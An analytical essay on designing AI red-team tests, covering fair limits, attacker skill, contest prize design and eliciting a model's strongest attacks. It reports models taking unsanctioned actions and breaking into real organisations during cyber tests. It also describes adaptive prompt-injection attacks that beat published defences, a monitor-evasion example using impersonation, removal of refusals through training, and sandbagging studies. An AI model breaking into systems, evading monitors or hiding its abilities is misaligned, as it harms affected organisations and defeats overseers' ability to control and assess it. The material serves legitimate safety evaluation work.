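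Isolation also excludes attacks that need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used to allow internet access as standard in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard, and Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against danger. Organisers can recover some realism by building a copy of the outside systems, although a model may act differently if it suspects they are not real.

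The two sets of records also show why "it has never done that" is weak evidence about an AI model. In its first review, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six break-ins at real organisations, about one per 23,500 runs. The institute's rate was about one in five. The models and tasks differed, and many of the 141,006 runs may never have reached the internet, so this is not a controlled comparison. But someone who knew only Anthropic's rate could easily have decided that a red team need not consider such behaviour.

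### Three questions to ask about a limit

Whether a limit spoils a result depends on the answers to three questions.

1. Did the organisers write it down before the test? If they didn't, they can forbid whatever turns out to work, as the umpires did in 2002.
2. Would it bind the real adversary? If so, it removes nothing that the adversary could have used.
3. If it wouldn't bind the real adversary, does the report narrow its conclusion to match?

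A limit is justified if the organisers wrote it down beforehand and the answer to at least one of the other two questions is yes. Containment usually depends on the third question, since a hostile model would not respect it. So does removing the two weapons from the design basis threat, if terrorists could obtain them. The public can learn that a plant withstood the specified attack, but the NRC keeps the full specification secret, so outsiders can't see exactly what the narrower claim leaves out.

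Four invented examples show how the questions apply to AI. In the first, a company tests whether its safeguards would stop a hostile coding model. Under the written plan, the red team has no internet access. The model will have none in normal use either, and engineers have confirmed that the connection is closed. The real adversary would face the same limit, so the company doesn't need to narrow its claim. If the company later connects the model to the internet, it will need a new test.

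A second company withholds its monitor's design from the red team for confidentiality, and says so in the plan. The red team succeeds in 3% of its attempts. In normal use, however, the model helps maintain the company's software, including the monitor, so it would have access to the design. The company can report that the monitor stopped 97% of attempts by attackers who didn't know how it worked. Reporting only that the monitor stops 97% of attacks would be misleading, because an attacker that knew the design might succeed more often.

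In the third example, a red-team model starts sending requests in the name of an engineer who is on holiday, and 30% of them succeed. A manager says that a real model would never think of this and deletes the attempts from the results. The limit fails the first question because the manager invented it after seeing the attack work. The manager's reason is also weak, because the red-team model did think of it. If the manager can show that the trick is impossible in the real system because engineers there must confirm requests with a physical security key, the report should describe the attack, give the 30% success rate, and explain why the company doesn't count it.

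The last company wants to know whether a model could persuade employees to approve a dangerous change. Its plan forbids the model to contact real employees, who haven't consented, and uses 20 paid volunteers instead. Two of them approve the change. The limit is justified if the company reports that the model persuaded two of 20 volunteers in a staged exercise. It can't conclude that the risk for its own staff is 10%, because they know the system better but may be reading the request late at night.

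## How much does the result depend on the attackers' skill, effort and pay?

Even with fair limits, a test can mislead if the attackers are unskilled or give up early. Machine-learning research offers the best measure of how much this matters, because the inventors of a defence have often published a reassuring figure from a weak attack before someone else tried a stronger attack on the same defence.

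### When stronger attackers try again

The early cases involved image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the program mislabels it, and researchers have published many defences against this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke defences from leading conferences using variants of simple, known attacks. Athalye and colleagues argued that a test is convincing only if it includes strong adaptive attacks.

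Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most researchers had stopped following this advice when they turned to language models. They tested 12 defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and for one the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

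The inventors had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks run on small budgets and not adapted to the defence. The table shows the percentage of the same 80 test cases in which a fixed attack and an adaptive automated attack each worked. The adaptive attacker had up to 800 tries at each case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
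|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing a defence on that model with the fixed attack would have produced a perfect score whether or not the defence worked. The adaptive attack is more informative. Against it, Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini a good deal but Gemini hardly at all. PIGuard helped both models, but the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed fell from 74% to 39% with it.

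Nasr and colleagues also measured how much secrecy helped one defence, MELON. On a third model, the automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so hiding the design stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

These results don't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which an AI agent settles its plan before reading any untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the test cases. Such defences suit only some tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, reports adaptive attacks on ten defences. Five had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero, and the adaptive attack got through four of those. Some defences that restrict what the whole system can do still gave protection. The agent in that comparison ran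 on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but the finding is consistent with Nasr and colleagues' reason for leaving out the defences they did.

Carlini worked on all three of the studies that broke published defences, and Tramèr worked on two. The results therefore partly reflect how much a few very good attackers can do against defences that their inventors believed in.

### People and automated attackers

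Against image classifiers, programs that used little compute were far better than people at finding attacks. Against language models, people were better for a time. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with their automated attacker on 29 combinations of model, defence and task. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the automated attacker succeeded on 69% of them.

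That comparison favors the human attackers, because it sets their combined results against a single run of a program. If ten attackers each break 30% of the combinations, independently of each other, together they will break about 97%. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues add that the program would probably have done better with several independent runs, and that people put more effort into some combinations than others.

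The program also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. In March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents working without human help had devised attack methods that beat more than 30 existing ones. Against one safety model, the best new method succeeded up to 80% of the time on requests it had not met before, compared with at most 50% for the older methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. (How to strengthen an AI attacker is the subject of the next section.)

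Evidence from ordinary computer security is mixed on whether people or AI agents make better attackers. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News* page, a December 2025 study by the company and Stanford found that purpose-built AI agents can outperform most human professionals at breaking into real systems, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan sells automated red teaming, so it has an interest in that result. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses a security contest in which a team of people working with AI got much further on the hardest challenge than any team of AI agents alone. But some of the agents lacked the administrator rights they needed to use their tools, so the contest results partly reflect that restriction. On another challenge, a human team that gave its AI nothing beyond the original instructions did no better than the fully automated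 teams. People seem to help when they have knowledge that the model lacks, and an organisation that can afford both kinds of attacker has little reason to use only one.

### Two paid competitions

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack AI models for money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 invented settings, such as one in which the model acts as a medical clerk and must not reveal other patients' records. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

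About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, and the average success rate per session was 12.7%. But participants eventually got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had asked for. A developer could truthfully cite the 3.4%, even though an attacker who can keep trying has a much closer to 100% chance of success.

The contest's rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided the $171,800 prize fund as follows. A "break" is a successful attack.

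| Prize | Total | How to win it |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | $86,000 | Rank among the top 40 to 100 participants |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Receive an equal share for each break |
| First to break | $25,800 | Be first to achieve every goal in a round against one model ($300 each) |
| Wrongful refusals | $10,000 | Find harmless requests that models refuse |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be among the first 50 new users to succeed ($100 each) |

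The ten participants with the most breaks could also get a fast-tracked job interview with Gray Swan or the institute. More than three-quarters of the money rewarded the number of breaks, and none rewarded their severity.

The rules banned automated tools to keep the contest fair. Real attackers would ignore such a ban, so the results are evidence about attacks that people write by hand.

Zou and colleagues don't report how many of the breaks each participant found. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts for a later three-week contest that offered $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

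The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and of the successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, while everyone else averaged two or three. Skill was even more concentrated in the most reusable attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in several settings with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. If its inventor had not taken part, the contest might have missed its most widely useful attack.

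The number of people who attacked the model, such as 464, is therefore a poor measure of how hard the test was. An organiser could learn more from adding one expert than from adding a thousand beginners. Reports should give both the number of participants and the spread of successes among them, so that readers can see how much the result depends on a few people.

Attackers could also have distorted the ranking of the models by giving some more attention than others. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a random default model, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of people who attacked a model and how often attacks on it succeeded. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the success rates, which depend on who took part and how they spent their time.

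Both contests offered about $86 in prize money per participant, and most of it went to the winners. That is very little for weeks of work, and far less than a criminal would earn by emptying a company's bank account. People still made hundreds of attempts each, so many must have had other motives, such as curiosity, reputation or the hope of a job. The prizes have since grown. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the second contest up to August 2026, and in October Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge with leading AI labs.

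### What the prizes reward

Paying attackers by the number of successes pushes them towards whichever method produces successes fastest. In the payroll example, suppose testers earn $10 for each success. Someone who sends 60 malicious emails an hour, of which 5% work, makes an average of $30 an hour. Someone who spends an hour preparing and making one call to the help desk, which works 40% of the time, makes an average of $4. Testers who want to earn more will therefore send emails, and the organisers will learn very little about attacks by phone.

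Paying people by the number of successes also rewards repetition. The largest family of attacks from the second contest has 63 entries in Dziemian and colleagues' collection, all minor variations by the same person. The 2025 rules limited this by paying each participant only once for each combination of goal and model, but someone with one effective attack could still be paid for many combinations.

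Prizes can reward refinement too. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, $200 went to whoever found the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The organisers wanted to encourage inventiveness, but participants who had already succeeded also had a reason to keep submitting versions of an attack that worked. This may help to explain why, for one Gemini model, 44% of submissions succeeded with the Spotlighting defence in place and only 29% without it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model so much weaker, so the difference is probably due more to how people played.

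Paying the first person to succeed encourages speed, which is useful if a developer wants to fix holes before a launch. But it gives people who join late, or who work slowly on something difficult, much less reason to try. The 2025 contest reduced this problem by requiring the winner to achieve every goal in a round against a model, so a quick success on the easiest goal earned nothing from that fund. But someone who achieved eight goals out of nine also earned nothing from it.

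A prize for the most *severe* finding would draw attention to the attacks that matter most. But someone has to judge severity, and a sponsor who does so has a reason to call an embarrassing attack minor. Testers might also ignore small flaws that become serious in combination. These are predictions, since neither contest offered such a prize.

A safeguard's risk depends on the best strategy open to an attacker, so organisers could pay for the strategy that succeeds most often when they repeat it themselves. The caller would then beat the emailer. The organisers need to repeat the strategy because some attacks succeed by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time.

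Organisers could also pay more for success against harder targets, since equal pay for every success encourages people to produce attacks that fail against more resistant models. Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, on the other models, where between 44% and 81% of them worked. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

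Whatever the prize is for, some participants will try to satisfy the judge without doing what the task intended. One goal in the 2025 contest was to make a model write in French against its instructions, and a participant passed the automatic check by having the model repeat "week-end" 100 times. Automated attackers do this too, so Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand.

None of these contests varied the prizes at random, so they can't show how much more effort larger prizes produce. The larger contest offered about four times as much money as the smaller one and drew about four times as many people, but it also lasted longer and used different models and tasks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found incentives ranging from fixed fees and prizes to appeals to help make AI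 safe, but it didn't test which worked best.

They did test the instructions that attackers receive, using AI models as the attackers. They rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 ways and used them to launch 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm in question and 18.7% when they didn't. Only some sets of instructions had examples or definitions, so something else about those sets could explain the differences, and people may respond differently from models. Still, a developer who reports a success rate without the instructions leaves out something that may have raised it by about half.

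### Sincere and assigned dissenters

Red-team members usually attack because it is their job, not because they want the safeguard to fail. Psychologists have studied a similar difference between people who sincerely disagree with a group and those the group appoints as devil's advocates.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from three other people but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high award. The dissenter was supposedly giving a true opinion in some groups and playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request in others, but the arguments were identical.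 Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the thoughts and noted which were original.

Earlier work had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for what they already believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. Some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, and sincere dissent did better than assigned dissent. Ozan Varol (2018), a popular writer, goes further, saying that groups with an appointed advocate hardly differed from groups with no dissenter.

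In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere opponent makes people think again, even when the opponent is wrong.

The experiments measured how dissent affected the listeners. The researchers had every dissenter give the same arguments, which deliberately removed any difference in how hard sincere and appointed dissenters would look for good ones. That difference is the main question for a red team, so the experiments don't show that hired attackers are useless. A successful attack also depends less on sincerity than an argument does. If a tester gets out of the building with the payroll records, the attack has worked whether or not the tester really wanted to steal them.

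Assigned dissent can also be better than other formal methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions. The study didn't compare either method with sincere dissent.

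The research is most relevant to what happens after an attack. Blue's staff may dismiss a red team's warning as part of its role, especially if the team only predicts that an attack would work. A red team that wants to persuade them should demonstrate the attack wherever it safely can.

### Professional red players

People who play the enemy professionally put more weight on preparation than on motive. Ian Sullivan, a civilian intelligence official with the US Army, played in twelve wargames in five years and commanded red, the enemy side, in nine. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (2024), he explains that red's players fight the same imagined wars repeatedly, while many of blue's players are trying out their war plans for the first time.

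People who play red repeatedly learn about blue as well as about the enemy they represent. Sullivan describes a game in which blue sent two kinds of ship to retake territory. Amphibious ships could land troops on a beach, but the army's transports needed a working port. Red concentrated its missiles on the amphibious ships, which never arrived, so the transports had nowhere to unload. A red team that knew only its own weapons might have fired at whichever ships came into range first.

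Pentagon observers once asked Sullivan how much better his red team was than the real enemy would be. He thought it probably was better, because it understood the blue side so well that he could have taken over as blue's commander immediately. A red team that knows more than the enemy can overstate the risk. An AI company's own engineers may have the same advantage when they attack a monitor they helped to build.

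A common mistake is to assume that the enemy thinks as we do. Sullivan cites a Chinese admiral, Shen Jinlong, who complained that the two sides in his navy's wargames were "like twins". The players representing the Americans had the same organisation, equipment and ideas as the Chinese side. The navy responded by setting up a permanent team at its college in Nanjing to study and play the Americans. People who play a hostile AI could easily make the same mistake. They might reject a plan because its 5,000 nearly identical steps would bore a person, even though the tedium wouldn't stop a model.

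Studying the enemy's doctrine, its official way of fighting, corrects this mistake but can lead to the opposite one, where red does only what the enemy's manuals prescribe. Sullivan treats doctrine as a starting point. He thinks red has to turn what it knows into a campaign and lead it, which he calls both art and science.

Two of his historical examples show why the manual isn't enough, although he uses them to make other points. The American plan for defending the Philippines in 1941 was to withdraw to the Bataan peninsula and hold out, but General Douglas MacArthur rewrote it just before the Japanese attack and tried to stop the landings on the beaches. In a 1982 exercise simulating a Soviet nuclear strike, President Reagan was supposed to board an airborne command post but refused to leave the White House. A red team that played the Americans strictly according to the manual would have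 failed to predict either decision.

An adversary specification can cause the same problem if it prescribes the enemy's methods instead of letting the red team choose how to attack. Typical enemy behaviour is still worth including as background, as long as the umpires let the red team depart from it.

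## How can an AI model be brought to attack as well as it can?

An AI model may fail as an attacker because the safeguard stopped it, or because it refused the job, misread its instructions, lacked a tool or ran out of time. Elicitation aims to remove every cause of failure except the safeguard. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of good practice from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power would have.

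Some of these gains are cheap. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open-weight model capture-the-flag challenges, where a player must break into a program or file to find hidden text. They raised its success rate by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%, using eight hours on a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The comparison somewhat favors the improved agents, because the best of them had several attempts at each challenge and the baseline agent had only one. But a real attacker could often make several attempts too.

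### Models that refuse to attack

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and an instruction to defeat a safeguard often looks like one. An evaluator who counts a refusal as a failed attack is crediting the safeguard with stopping an attack the model never attempted.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss before release. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then made a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on a general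 science test. After further training in biology and web browsing, it beat the human experts' score of about 20% on the questions it had refused. Removing refusals did not improve results on hacking tasks, because the original model never refused them.

Many researchers don't report how they treat refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) adapted methods from seven academic studies of AI persuasion, five of which did not mention refusals. Scoring refusals as zero measures the performance users will get from the model, while excluding them measures how well it performs when it attempts the task.

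For simple knowledge tests, evaluators can get around refusals without changing the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A to D, which gives an answer even when the model's most likely response is a refusal. An attack on a safeguard may take hundreds of steps, so evaluators can't extract one this way and usually need a helpful-only version of the model.

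Replacing the released model with a helpful-only version changes what the test measures. Suppose a company relies on the model's own training and on a monitor that watches its actions. The released model refuses 90 of 100 requests to attack, and the monitor stops six of the other ten attacks, so 4% succeed. The helpful-only version tries all 100 and the monitor stops 60, so 40% succeed. An outsider who asked the released model to attack could expect the 4% rate. An AI control evaluation needs the 40% rate, which measures how well the monitor works alone, because a model with hostile aims of its own would not refuse to pursue them.

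The helpful-only version is also a slightly different model. The extra training may have made it less skilled, or made its habits easier or harder for a monitor to recognise. The company should compare the two versions on harmless tasks and state in its report which one attacked. A helpful-only model also attacks only because it is told to, so it may stop once it has done what the instructions literally require.

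### Instructions, examples and tools

Better instructions help a model that has misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. Wei and colleagues had the model write these instructions itself. After each failed attempt, it read the record of that attempt and its own earlier revisions, then wrote an addition to the task description for the next attempt. Each revision took only one extra call to the model, and the model solved more challenges than it did in the same number of attempts with unchanged instructions.

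Worked examples help a model that doesn't know what a good attack looks like, and they may have raised the success rate in the experiment by Feffer and colleagues. Someone has to find or write them, and a model that copies them too closely may neglect other strategies. An evaluator can reduce that risk by using examples of several different attacks.

Tools help only if the model was failing because it lacked them. Wallace and colleagues found that web browsing and removing refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology. In hacking challenges, the same model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

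The software around a model, often called a scaffold, passes it instructions, runs its commands and keeps track of its work. A mistake in the scaffold can make a capable attacker fail. For example, if it cuts off the last paragraph of the instructions, the model may fail every time because of a fault that takes five minutes to fix. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of failed attempts, which takes more staff time than computing time. They should fix any fault that a person without special expertise could recognise and correct, because a real attacker would fix it too.

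A more ambitious improvement is to have a model redesign its own scaffold. Wei and colleagues repeatedly asked their model for a new workflow, showing it how earlier ones had scored. It found workflows that were better than the original, but progress was uneven because scores varied so much between workflows.

### More attempts and more computing time

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, a model may use. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran alongside the testing company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though the total cost grows quickly with many tasks and repeats.

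A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* described a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. That length was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

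The number of tokens a task needed rose roughly as a power of the time a person would need for it, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A red team with a tight token limit will lose its slow attacks first, and readers of its report may wrongly conclude that the safeguard stopped them.

Low token limits are useful for comparing models. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress from model to model, because without it the models succeed so often that the limits of their abilities can't be calculated. This reason for a cap doesn't apply when the goal is to find the strongest attack.

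A larger token budget helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks. On difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On a software engineering benchmark, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a limit set for an older model may be too low for a newer one.

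A model that often reaches its token limit may still gain little from a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model used up its tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) suggests one possible reason. When investigating security incidents, the agent often used extra budget to run more searches after it had already missed the crucial clue.

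An evaluator can also spend the same tokens on several separate attempts. If a model makes *n* attempts at a case and *c* of them succeed, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from those *n* include at least one success is:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If three of 12 attempts succeed, one attempt has a 25% chance of success, and four attempts have a 75% chance of including at least one success. Separate attempts help a model that sometimes starts badly and can't recover. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that once an attempt passed a certain length, starting again improved results more than continuing.

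Whether repeated attempts should count depends on the adversary specification. An attacker working on a stolen copy of a program can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but one who keeps typing the wrong password may lock the account. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts would be feasible on a stolen copy but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. If a single failure would expose the attacker, the evaluator should let the model practise elsewhere, then report its success rate for one attempt.

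The specification should also state whether the attacker learns if an attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to hard academic questions. The extra submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but by only nine when they didn't. A red-team model that sees the monitor's verdict after every attempt could have a similar advantage over a real attacker that doesn't.

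### Training the attacker

Sometimes a model has an ability that no one can bring out by asking. To find out whether training would bring it out, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training them to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. Each model performed well only with the password, so its score with the password measured how much ability there was to recover. The researchers then tried to recover that ability without the password.

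The first method tested was fine-tuning, or further training, on demonstrations of good answers. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because each answer contains so little information. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When a weaker model wrote them, the locked model often stayed well below its true ability however many it was trained on.

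Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate a good answer but someone can recognise one. In one version, the model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If one answer in 10,000 is right, a round of 640 has only about a 6% chance of containing a right answer, so most rounds have nothing useful to reinforce.

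Those results are from models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Later papers, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), have used the same idea to compare elicitation methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reported tests on models ten times larger. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance in both password-locked models in the main experiment. The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming. Training the model not to refuse didn't work. An evaluator who wants a better attacker should therefore fine-tune it on demonstrations of attacks, since demonstrations of ordinary programming may not help.

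Researchers have also tried to make the hidden ability harder to reach. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests "circuit-broken" models, in which a missing password changes the internal activity as well as the answers. Giving the model the beginning of an answer to continue recovered part of the hidden ability. This method needs no training, so it is easy to try first.

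Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons, because the researchers installed a simple switch and made sure the ability was there to recover. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. A real model's failure to attack might also depend on its circumstances in a more complicated way. Success with password-locked models should therefore be treated as a minimum requirement. If a method can't recover an ability known to be there, its failure to find one in another model shouldn't reassure anyone.

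Demonstrations have a more basic limit, because someone must be able to supply them. If a model could attack better than any human or any other model, nobody could show it how to perform at its best. Reinforcement learning might still work, but *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines how a model could resist it by avoiding the successful actions that training would reinforce. (The next section takes up models that hold back on purpose.)

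A model that sometimes succeeds at a task can supply its own demonstrations. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful attempts at practice challenges and fine-tuned their model on them. Five passes through these examples improved its results on new challenges. Ten passes made its attempts less varied, so it gained less from trying again. This is a serious drawback for a red team that is supposed to search widely.

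Reinforcement learning is the most expensive of these methods, and it can yield little improvement. To imitate an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, but the improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts, and having the model choose the best of several next steps, never added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which its earlier training was already meant to correct.

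Training can also teach a model new skills instead of bringing out those it already had. Researchers can easily tell the difference in a password-locked model, because they know its score with the password, but not in an ordinary model. A safeguard test can tolerate some new learning, since a slightly overtrained attacker leads it to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error. The test's report should still describe the attacker as a model trained to attack, because the untrained model might attack less well.

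### Plans from human experts

Extra computing time does little for a model that has chosen the wrong strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents whose job was to improve other models. On the hardest test, the agents spent about 14 million more tokens refining their initial strategy and raised the score by one problem, which could have been chance. A human expert can supply a different strategy for the model to carry out.

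There is little published evidence on how much such plans add. Wallace and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they gave models hints in simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps. None of the models they tested, including gpt-oss and OpenAI's stronger o3, could complete these exercises without hints. Some succeeded with hints, although gpt-oss often failed to make full use of them. Those models date from 2025, and AISI has since tested models that can complete far longer exercises unaided.

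Wei and colleagues ruled out all outside help because it makes it hard to tell whether the danger comes from the model or the helper. This is a good reason to report assisted and unassisted attacks separately, as the European bank tests do when testers receive a leg-up, but a weaker reason to leave experts out. A hostile model might have months to think of a plan that the red-team model didn't find in an afternoon, and an expert's plan can stand in for that extra time. However, experts are expensive and may think of attacks that suit a person better than a model.

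### When to stop

Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts, and the number of steps in each, until the results stop improving, then showing the curve in the report. McFadyen and colleagues put a number on this. They measured the slope at the end of the curve:

slope = (success at the limit − success at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of percentage points the success rate gains for each tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers called growth weak if the slope was below one. If an attacker succeeds 30% of the time with 25 million tokens and 33% with 50 million, the slope is about 10, so an evaluator who stops there has stopped too early. All ten models they examined on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

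A flat performance curve shows only that more of the same resource would add little; other changes may still improve results. On a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million and gained only 0.3 points. But letting the models submit more than one answer, and counting the best, raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, with most of the gain coming within three submissions.

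The curve may also be flat because of the test's own setup, such as a limit on the number of steps or software that loses track of earlier work. An evaluator should therefore try at least one different kind of method before stopping, and check the remaining failures for causes that are easy to fix. If the model kept choosing the same bad strategy, a new plan will help more than additional tokens.

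The adversary's resources set another limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that elicitation should reflect the resources available to the attackers it is worried about. The review rated this policy fairly highly but said the developer should specify those resources. For safeguards against criminals, an evaluator can compare what a successful attack would earn with Irregular's measure of its cost, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure usually falls as the token limit rises, because more attempts succeed, and then rises again as hopeless attempts run for longer. At its lowest point, a criminal with a budget gets the most successes for the money. A hostile model using its developer's computing time might not need to keep the cost per success low, so the evaluator should raise the token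 limit past that point when testing safeguards against one.

### Why the final test needs new cases

Evaluators who repeatedly refine an attack on the same cases risk fitting it to the peculiarities of those cases. Suppose they write 20 versions of the instructions, each with a long-run success rate of 30%, and try every version on 50 cases. If the results are independent, the best version will typically score about 42% by chance alone. On new cases, it would succeed about 30% of the time.

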